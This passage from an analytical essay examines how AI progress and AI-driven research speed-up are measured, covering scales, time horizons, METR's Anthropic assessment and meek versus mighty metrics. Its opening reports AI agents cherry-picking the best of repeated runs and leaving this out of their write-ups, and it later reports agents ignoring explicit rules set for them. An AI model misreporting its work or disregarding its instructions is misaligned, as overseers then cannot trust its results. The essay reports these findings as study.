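Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. Among ten runs that differ only by chance, the best is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can seem to work. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. A person would have to check all such work, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

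The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the technique but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models therefore have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

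This is only one invention, and Epoch AI chose one that had worked. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to match it, so the 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as productive as a researcher. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a numerical target. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' authors graded the results. Having them grade avoids the randomness of peer review, and the agents can't have read the answers beforehand because the papers were unpublished.

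The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The graders rejected both of the papers by Claude Opus 4.8, according to MIT Technology Review, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same kinds of failure in a check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that the agents ignored explicit rules about exploration time, the frequency of automated reviews and paper length. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may grade a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the papers fell so far short that harsh grading probably isn't the main explanation.

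### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

AI companies report much larger effects on their own work. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

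The Decoder reports that token output per researcher at OpenAI more than doubled with GPT-5.6. Token output measures how much researchers use the model, not how much they gain from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates none of the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in AI self-improvement.

If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall gain is

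speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | That share becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last column is the limit set by the work that AI doesn't speed up. AI that writes 80% of the code does less than 80% of the work. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code and AI now writes 80% of it without taking any of their time, the job takes 60% as long, a speed-up of 1.7. Time spent reviewing the AI's code lowers the speed-up further.

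The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they write more code when it takes less effort. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the company didn't save four years of labour it would have paid for.

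Kwa (2026), in a METR note that some colleagues disagree with, estimates the research speed-up from the eightfold rise in code. In a standard economic model, if researchers spend half their time coding, research output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of all other inputs. If those other inputs stay the same, eight times the code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

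This estimate of the research speedup barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, researchers shift most of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding 23 times faster to produce the extra code. Research then speeds up by a factor of 2.7. If the elasticity is 2, coding is only 4.8 times faster, but research speeds up by a factor of 2.9.

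The value of each line of code matters more. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the research speed-up falls to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also nearly useless, it falls to 1.5. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

Research also needs compute, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa cites a rough rule that the pace of overall progress scales with the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55, so a 2.8-fold speed-up in research labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. The same company can therefore have an eightfold rise in code, a 2.8-fold rise in research labour and a 1.8-fold rise in the pace of progress in the same quarter.

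### The pace of progress inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff held about 15 interviews at the company and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.8-fold. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

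The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

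This measure of research productivity therefore has the same scale problem as the index. If a one-point gain represents less capability at 170 than at 140, Anthropic's research has accelerated less than the estimate implies. It is also uncertain how closely these benchmarks relate to work without a clear specification.

Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

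In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much.

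### From time horizons to research speed-up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that forecasts research speed from time horizons. It predicts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In the original version, the forecasters guess the time horizon of such an AI and extend the trend in horizons to estimate how much effective compute it needs. Another part of the model estimates which coding tasks AI can do at each level of capability, then combines AI and human labour to calculate how much AI speeds up coding. Faster coding speeds up algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute and leads to more capable AI.

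The result depends mainly on the horizon the forecasters choose and on how much easier each doubling of that horizon is than the last. They acknowledge that people strongly disagree about how much easier the doublings get, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Some critics would extrapolate the trend over calendar time instead of effective compute, because Moore's law followed calendar time more closely than it followed the chip industry's spending. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model that forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research.

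The forecasters' 2026 update gives most weight to how much AI speeds up coding, and assumes that this speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the speed-up minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. If the current speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 takes 44 months.

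The choice of scale also affects the forecast date. Suppose the speed-up is now 2 and its excess over 1 doubles every five months, so the speed-up is growing by about 7% a month. If the speed-up itself keeps growing at that rate instead, it doubles every ten months and takes 33 months to reach 20. Both assumptions start from the same speed-up and growth rate, but the speed-up reaches 20 a year later under the second.

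Forecasts based on horizons, coding speed-up and company revenue give similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. However, the same forecasters guessed the main parameters for all three, and say they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views. They also rely partly on surveys of Anthropic staff, in which the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Claude and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

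### Have general metrics predicted research productivity?

General metrics have predicted the direction of change in AI research productivity but not its size. Time horizons and index scores rose through 2025 and 2026, and so did most estimates of how much AI speeds up research. But Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

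A proper test of whether general capability scores predict research productivity would compare several models' scores with independent measurements of how much each model speeds up research. Nobody has published such a comparison. METR's developer experiments cover ordinary software work, and they became unreliable as AI became more useful. METR's estimate for Anthropic is based on a capability index, so using it to show that such an index predicts research productivity would be circular.

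The metrics are probably a better guide to engineering than to research judgement. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do the engineering but couldn't answer the questions, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude chose the wrong next step. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated the November 2025 model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time and the April 2026 model's 64% of the time. This suggests that judgement is improving, but a score above 50% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researcher, because every case began with a mistake by the researcher.

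## One series of models on every scale

Real models differ in many ways at once, so the effect of the metric is easier to see in an invented series. Suppose a developer trains four models, each using 90 times the compute of the one before and making half as many errors per step of a task. Under Hoffmann's formula, halving the reducible loss takes 90 times the compute, and Fogelson and colleagues argue that rare errors fall at the same rate as that loss.

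| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 90 | 8,100 | 729,000 | |
| Error per step | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | |
| Step accuracy | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.75% | slowing |
| Nines | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | steady |
| Success on a 20-step task | 12% | 36% | 60% | 78% | steady, then slowing |
| Elo gain on the 20-step task | – | 242 | 173 | 145 | slowing |
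| 50% horizon, in steps | 6.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 55.1 | accelerating |

Step accuracy rises by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, because each model makes half as many errors as the one before. On the logarithmic scale of nines, each halving of the error rate adds 0.3.

A model passes the 20-step task only if it gets every step right, so its success rate is its step accuracy raised to the 20th power. The gains in success rate are 24, 24 and 17 points. Progress would seem to slow from the start on a 2-step task and accelerate on a 200-step one, as with short and long answers on a benchmark.

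The Elo row treats the 20-step task as an opponent with a fixed rating and each success as a win. Model B's odds of success are about four times Model A's, which is worth 242 points. The next two models multiply the odds by 2.7 and 2.3. Once errors are rare, halving them doubles the odds, so later models would each gain about 120 points, though someone who saw only these four might wrongly expect the gains to keep shrinking toward zero.

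By the step-error formula, the 50% horizon roughly doubles whenever the error per step halves.

### Why the horizon doubles despite poor returns

The horizon's elasticity with respect to compute is only ln 2 ÷ ln 90, or about 0.15. Model D adds 28 steps to the horizon, four times as many as Model B added, but takes 8,100 times as much extra compute to do so. Each added unit of compute therefore lengthens the horizon about 1/2,000 as much as it did for Model B.

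The horizon grows exponentially over time only if compute does. If compute grows fivefold a year, the developer can train the next model in the series, and double the horizon, every 2.8 years. If compute instead grows each year by the amount used to train Model A, the first doubling takes 89 years and the second takes another 8,010.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.454 for real models. At that elasticity, going from Model A's compute to Model D's would lengthen the horizon about 460-fold instead of 8-fold.

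Like the step-error formula, the table assumes independent errors at a constant rate and no self-correction. The true horizons are shorter than those in the table if accuracy falls during a task, and longer if the model corrects itself. If Model A corrected half of its mistakes, it would match Model B without 90 times the compute. Sinha and colleagues also found that deleting earlier turns from a model's context made it less likely to repeat its mistakes, another gain that needs no extra training.

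The series also assumes that training methods stay the same and that errors can keep falling towards zero. The link between errors and loss is only approximate when a model gets 10% of its steps wrong.

### Bounded and unbounded metrics

The choice of measure also affects whether a developer with less compute appears to catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and better methods raise the first developer's effective compute about 3.9-fold a year. The frontier developer gets the same improvements on top of its rising budget, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. In the paper's model, the gap in log-loss between the two widens at first and then shrinks towards zero.

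In July 2026 Fogelson and colleagues worked out which other measures behave this way. They consider measures that change smoothly with compute and never get worse as it rises. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two such developers always vanishes in the end, however much faster one developer's compute grows, and "mighty" otherwise.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek. More compute never lowers the score, and the score can't pass the limit, so it must approach some highest level, which may be below 100%. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the score stays within a tenth of a point of that level. The faster developer reaches that amount first, but the slower one's compute also grows without end, so it gets there too. From then on, their scores differ by at most a tenth of a point. The same argument works for any smaller margin, so the gap shrinks to zero.

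For measures without an upper limit, the dividing line is log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. It grows so slowly that going from 10²⁴ operations to 10⁴⁸ adds only 0.69, using natural logarithms.

To see why this is the dividing line, suppose one developer's compute grows as *b*^*t* and the other's as *a*^*t*, with *b* > *a* > 1. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in proportion to time, so the ratio of the logarithms settles at ln *b* ÷ ln *a*. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. At growth rates of 14-fold and 3.9-fold, the gap in a measure equal to log log *C* would settle at about 0.66.

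Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure is meek exactly when the measure divided by log log *C* tends to zero. The proof requires that the measure's slope, when plotted against log log *C*, eventually stops switching between rising and falling. Without this condition, a score could rise in one-point jumps that became ever rarer. It could grow more slowly than log log *C* on average, yet after every jump the faster developer would lead by a full point until the other caught up.

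They also show that a measure's classification stays the same if both developers' compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

### Two developers on the same scales

At the growth rates of 14-fold and 3.9-fold, the frontier developer would halve its error per step about every 1.7 years and the fixed-budget developer about every 3.3 years. The next table shows how far ahead the frontier developer is on each measure. Both developers start with Model A, and the rates are rounded so that the frontier developer halves its error twice in the time the fixed-budget developer takes to halve its error once.

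| Years | Step accuracy (points) | 20-step success (points) | Nines | Elo points | 50% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 2.5 | 24 | 0.3 | 173 | 14 |
| 6.8 | 1.9 | 28 | 0.6 | 277 | 83 |
| 13.6 | 0.6 | 11 | 1.2 | 492 | 1,664 |
| 27.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 964 | 452,000 |

The first two measures can't exceed 100%, so the gaps on them eventually close. The other three have no limit here, and their gaps keep growing. Nines and Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of compute, so their gaps eventually grow by a steady amount each year, while the gap on the horizon measure grows exponentially.

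Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would want different columns. One checks a coding agent's work at regular intervals, wants it to be right each time, and will eventually see almost no difference between the two developers' models. The other wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible and will see the frontier model's advantage grow.

A bounded measure can also be a poor guide to harm. If compute grows fivefold a year in the invented series, the error rate falls by about 22% a year. But if more capable models do more damage per error, and that damage grows by more than 28% a year, the expected harm per step still rises. Fogelson and colleagues give a similar example of misaligned behaviour, where the rate of incidents is bounded but the resulting harm may not be.

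Whether a measure is bounded depends on how models improve as well as on the scale. If no amount of compute could lower the error per step below 0.1%, nines would stop at 3 and the horizon at 693 steps. Every gap in the table would eventually close. The same happens to Elo ratings in a game such as Hex once both players approach perfect play. Nobody can tell from a few years of data whether a time horizon has such a limit, so calling it mighty assumes the present trend will continue.

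### Slow convergence and rewards by rank

The theorems cover only the long run, and a gap that eventually vanishes can widen for years first. In the two-developer example, the lead in step accuracy peaks after 3.4 years, and the lead on the 20-step task peaks after about 5.5 years. On a 1,000-step task, the lead would grow for about 17 years and reach 86 points. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that the frontier developer's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row.

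The timing also depends on the scaling exponent. The gap in log-loss peaks after about three years with an exponent of 0.155, but after nearly ten years with the 0.057 from Kaplan's older experiments.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the delay with METR's time horizons. They use the older doubling time of seven months and start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023. By their formulas, the gap on four-minute tasks peaks at about 10 percentage points in early 2025, while the gap on four-hour tasks keeps widening until about 2028, when it reaches 47 points. They present these as stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and real horizons have since grown faster.

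The slower developer may also fall further behind in time even as the gap in scores closes. In the example, it takes twice as long as the frontier developer to reach each level of performance. It is 3.4 years behind when the frontier developer has been working for 6.8 years, and 13.6 years behind after 27.2. This matters for export controls on AI chips. Fogelson and colleagues argue that if a capability becomes dangerous once models pass a fixed threshold, restricting a rival's compute delays the danger but doesn't prevent it. The delay could still be long enough to be useful.

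The fixed-budget developer catches up only because it also gets better hardware and methods. If frontier companies keep their best methods secret, catching up takes longer, but it still happens on bounded measures as long as the fixed-budget developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

Small gaps can also bring large rewards when only rank matters, as when a government gives a contract to whichever model scores best. Fogelson and colleagues exclude these rewards from their classification because the rewards depend on several developers' scores. In the example, the frontier developer leads by only 0.8 points on the 20-step task after 27 years, but a buyer who could measure that difference would always choose the frontier model. In practice, noise would often hide the lead, so in a trial of 100 such tasks the frontier model would win outright about 54% of the time and almost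 always tie otherwise.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a rough comparison with the theory because their developers often use less compute than the developers of leading closed models. The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models* puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-model developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests.

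On Epoch AI's index, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, between January and May 2026. The lag had averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025. Both lags count an open model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. Requiring a higher estimated score lengthens the 2026 lag to six months.

The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

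Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months on METR's time horizons. Closed models' horizons have been doubling every 5.5 months, so a closed model's horizon is 1.74 times as long as an open model's. If the lag and the doubling time hold, that ratio stays constant but the gap in hours grows, from about 5 hours when the closed model's horizon is 12 hours to 51 hours when it is 120. On an index that rises in a straight line, the same lag gives a constant gap, and on a benchmark near its ceiling it gives almost no gap.

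Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. This supports their argument only weakly, because scores on that test can't exceed 100%, so some convergence would appear anyway.

Companies that make open models also don't have the fixed budgets the theory assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and nearly twice as many to train Kimi K2.5, released about half a year later. Kimi K2.5 scored only 1.8 index points below GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. GPT-5 used perhaps 11 times as much training compute, though Epoch AI labels its compute figure for that model speculative.

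## Whether any measure is privileged

Progress across the four invented models slows, stays steady or accelerates depending on the row of the table. If equal steps on one scale were equal steps in capability itself, that scale would be privileged, and its description of progress would be right and the others misleading. Arguments such as "returns to compute are diminishing, so recalcitrance is rising" depend on whether such a scale exists. Recalcitrance is Bostrom's term for the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence.

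### Order without distance

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no current measure is privileged. Current measures rank models in roughly the right order, but the distances between models' scores mean little.

The argument depends on two steps. The first goes from a measurement to the thing measured, such as from a score on a maths test to the ability to answer questions of that kind. The second goes from that ability to what people care about, which is being good at maths. Both steps usually preserve order, so a pupil with a higher score is probably better at maths, but they preserve the size of the difference only if both follow nearly exact laws. Sprinting comes close to this, since someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. In football, faster players are better, other things being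 equal, but doubling a player's speed wouldn't make them twice as good.

The gap between two Elo ratings can depend on how small a difference the evaluator can detect. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. An Elo rating based on these decisions would put Alice far ahead in the first case and barely ahead in the second.

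The order in which models rank may also depend on the measure. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, repeated its tests of three hypotheses on two other capability scales. All three held on Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, but only two held on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. If capability has several dimensions, there may be no single correct order. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found different numbers of underlying abilities in language models (one, two or three), partly because they tested different sets of models.

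One objection is that nobody can call a scale distorted without some idea of the undistorted one. Lewis accepts that people have such an idea, since they know that the happiness of a childhood isn't proportional to the dollar value of the birthday presents, and that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. People can therefore rank some gaps between countries as well as some countries. Ranking gaps is enough to judge whether progress is accelerating, because that requires only comparing the latest year's gain with the previous year's. If people could consistently rank every gap in a closely spaced series of models, their rankings would determine an interval scale.

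In practice, such judgements soon become too difficult. Lewis asks whether the gap between China and Turkey is larger than the gap between Turkey and Norway. For AI, popular impressions and Ho and colleagues' index already differ on whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was the bigger advance.

### Michell's challenge to psychometrics

Lewis draws on an older dispute about psychological tests. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, separated the task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the task of finding a way to measure it. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accused psychologists of skipping the first task without noticing.

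An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. The levels of a quantity also add up, as a one-metre rod and a two-metre rod together make three metres. Michell shows which comparisons require this extra structure. Suppose models A, B and C are in ascending order, and we ask whether C divided by B is larger than B divided by A. Order alone can't tell us, because the first ratio has both a larger numerator and a larger denominator. Any question about whether relative progress is speeding up has this form.

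Choosing a type of scale doesn't settle whether any measure is privileged. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a hypothetical capability score from item response theory as an example of an interval scale, because its zero is arbitrary. On Michell's view, the structure of the attribute determines which relabellings of the scores are allowed, and researchers have to establish that structure first.

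Michell also raises a puzzle about error. Suppose every question had a strict ability threshold, so that anyone above it always passed and anyone below it always failed. The results would rank people and questions but not show how far apart they are. Item response models estimate these distances from the less orderly results of real tests. If that disorder is error, removing it would make the distances impossible to estimate, whereas in other sciences reducing error improves measurement.

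Lewis suggests that a success rate may be a real property of the test-taker, and so more informative than a simple pass. This is plausible for language models, which generate text partly at random. But developers can reduce the randomness, and it would be odd if the difference in capability between two models depended on that setting.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had answered an earlier version of the charge by pointing out that researchers routinely test item response models against data and reject the ones that fit badly. Researchers can't test whether ability is a quantity without making other assumptions, such as a particular curve, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that the charge concerned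 psychometricians, not their models. The 2008 paper adds that test designers often discard questions that fit badly, so a good fit proves little.

For AI indices, Michell has the stronger argument. Curves that imply different distances fit Ho and colleagues' data about equally well, so we can't tell from the fit which distances are real.

Michell recommends more specific tests, known as cancellation conditions. Suppose a score depends only on a model's ability plus a test's easiness. If model A does at least as well on test 2 as model B does on test 1, and B does at least as well on test 3 as model C does on test 2, then A must do at least as well on test 3 as C does on test 1. The condition uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order can't change the result. AI is well suited to checking these conditions because researchers can run the same model on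 the same question thousands of times.

Failing the test wouldn't prove that ability isn't a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that very able people may find a question harder than others do if they look for an overcomplicated answer. Passing would support an interval scale for answering questions, but extending that scale to usefulness or general ability would need a further argument.

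### The simplest law

Another way to choose a scale is to pick the one that makes the laws simplest. Success rates on many tests follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. The curves look fairly symmetrical, and many tests take a similar number of tenfold increases in compute to go from nearly impossible to nearly solved. When plotted against compute itself, the curves become lopsided and their widths differ greatly. Several other measures, including nines of reliability and the logarithm of the time horizon, rise roughly linearly with log compute.

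The pattern of curves across tasks can give an empirical reason to prefer one scale. Suppose the curves for all tasks were exact copies of one another, shifted left or right. Stretching one part of the scale more than another would widen some curves and not others, so they would no longer match. With enough different shifts, only changes of zero and unit would keep all the curves identical in shape, so the pattern would determine an interval scale. Michell's cancellation conditions test for this same additive structure.

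This also works when the curves are asymmetrical. The formula that Fogelson and colleagues derive for multi-token answers gives an asymmetrical curve against log compute, where going from 50% to 90% takes about 1.6 times as many tenfold increases in compute as going from 10% to 50%. Changing the length of the answer only shifts that curve, so the curves for different lengths are still exact copies of each other.

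Test design is a more serious problem. If each question had a strict ability threshold, a model's score would be the share of questions with thresholds below its ability, and the shape of the curve would reflect the designer's choice of questions.

Similar widths could also come from the way tests are replaced. Suppose designers aim for tests that last about 18 months, and effective compute grows by a constant factor each year. All the tests will then have the same width against log effective compute, whatever the true scale of ability.

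The mix of questions can even change the mathematical form of the apparent scaling law. Fogelson and colleagues cite an argument that this happens with repeated attempts. For example, if a model has a 50% chance on every question and its attempts are independent, ten attempts leave 0.1% of the questions unsolved, and that share falls exponentially with further attempts. If its chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, it still solves half of them on the first attempt, but ten attempts leave 9% unsolved, and the share falls roughly as a power law.

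A fairer test would track performance on individual questions, chosen in advance, across models of different sizes trained by the same method. If the curves for those questions still had the same shape, test design couldn't easily explain it. The fitted slopes for whole benchmarks differ, which gives some reason to doubt that the curves for individual questions would match.

Even if the curves matched, the scale would be a poor guide to returns, because defining capability as the logarithm of effective compute guarantees that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds one unit. Lewis also says that a tenfold gain in effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

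Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises performance by about one human standard deviation. The estimate is based on exams, programming contests and AIME problems, and has large error bars. This scale relates performance to people, but a standard deviation describes how people's scores are spread, so it needn't represent the same gain in ability at every level.

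### A unit from theory

Current measures may be like early thermometers, as Lewis suggests, citing the philosopher Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature*. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points disagree slightly in between, because the liquids expand differently. Nobody could check them against the true temperature, since thermometers were the only way to measure it. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer that agreed best with others of the same type, and favoured air thermometers. Thermodynamics later defined temperature independently of any material. The ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other.

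A comparable theory of AI would need fixed points, but at present even the published scales change. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's index has had three named versions since 2024, and that the company has also re-based it at least five times without renaming it. In the paper's comparisons of the same models' scores before and after a re-basing, the median ratios ranged from 0.56 to 0.88.

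The theory would also have to explain what makes one task require exactly twice as much ability as another, which Michell says psychologists can't do for human tests. To be convincing, it would have to predict how well a model does on a new kind of task before anyone tests it, and account for the effects of rewording a question or reordering its options. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing evaluations on an explicit theory of capability, says that sensitivity to such changes conflicts with assumptions inherited from human testing.

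Lewis suggests some starting points, including the regular scaling laws for log-loss and the division of work into elementary actions. But AI measures differ in the shape of their curves, whereas thermometers disagreed only slightly, and people's shared intuitions about capability are much weaker than those about heat.

Physics also allows more choice of scale than the analogy suggests. A commenter on Lewis's essay asks why the step from 10 to 100 kelvins shouldn't equal the step from 100 to 1,000. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed such a scale in 1848, essentially the logarithm of the one that replaced it. Thermodynamics gave both scales a physical meaning and an exact conversion between them. With a theory of AI, we might likewise be free to call progress linear or exponential, but everyone would agree on what each description implied.

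### Choosing a scale by its purpose

Fogelson and colleagues treat the choice of metric as a decision about how capabilities matter. Designers usually pick metrics that rank models well and don't require the size of a gap between models to mean anything. To say how large a gap is, we have to know what the difference is worth to someone.

Decision theory shows how a buyer's preferences could produce a proper unit. Suppose a buyer is indifferent between getting model B and tossing a coin for model A or model C. The steps from A to B and from B to C are then equally valuable to that buyer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a sufficiently consistent set of such preferences determines an interval scale.

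This approach gives each buyer a different scale, so it can't tell us how fast AI is improving in general. Its supporters can reply that the question is incomplete until it specifies a buyer. The approach is also a better basis for choosing a scale than Felten's appeal to what chess officials had found convenient, because it starts from the consequences of a gain.

Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad option when a common unit is necessary. People don't need a conversion formula to see why a doubling of unemployment would matter. Fogelson and colleagues similarly call revenue "a singularly important metric", because it helps determine whether companies can keep increasing compute.

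But economic results can lag behind capability or jump ahead of it. Lewis notes that agentic coding transformed programming while time horizons stayed on trend. Another commenter on Lewis's essay points out that, on the current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Revenue growth would therefore have to slow, even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

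For an intelligence explosion, the relevant use of a model is AI research. Whether progress accelerates depends on *r*, the returns to software research, regardless of the scale used to measure capability. This doesn't make research productivity the true measure of capability, because a model that doubles the speed of AI research might be excellent or useless at medicine. The model may also help one company more than another that has fewer chips for experiments, so research productivity depends on the company as well as the model. Unlike a buyer's preferences, though, how much a model speeds up research isn't a matter of taste.

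### Are diminishing returns rising recalcitrance?

Claims that returns to compute diminish often rest on loss curves, as in Forethought's *Scaling Paradox*. If Lewis is right, these curves describe one measure and not capability itself. Playing strength in Hex, by contrast, rose more than proportionally with compute. If we instead measure capability by the logarithm of effective compute because it is simple, returns to effective compute diminish by definition. A future theory might permit both a scale and its logarithm, as thermodynamics does. For a buyer, returns diminish only if the value of the work rises more slowly than compute.

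The inference to rising recalcitrance has a separate flaw. By "effort", Bostrom meant design effort, which can produce better methods without any more compute. Returns to compute with fixed methods don't show whether better methods are getting harder to find. If "effort" meant adding compute instead, recalcitrance would just be the compute needed for each extra unit of capability, and the second half of the claim would repeat the first.

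A feedback loop may still accelerate even if recalcitrance is rising on some scale. For example, the standard growth model with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5 gives *r* = 2. The table applies this model to a case where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the amount of research is proportional to software efficiency. The starting values are set to 1.

| Software efficiency | Effort per added unit of efficiency | Effort per 1% gain in efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency |
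|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |

Recalcitrance falls if we measure progress in units of efficiency and rises if we measure it in percentages, which amounts to using the logarithm of efficiency. Growth accelerates in either case, because the supply of AI researchers rises faster than the effort needed for each percentage gain.

The second column's scale is more informative for this purpose. In this model, a unit of efficiency is also a unit of research labour, so Bostrom's optimization power and intelligence have the same unit. The growth rate is then one divided by recalcitrance, and recalcitrance rises exactly when *r* is below 1. On this scale, the claim that recalcitrance is rising is a definite prediction that self-improvement will slow down. Testing it requires evidence on research productivity, which the exponent of a loss curve doesn't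 provide.
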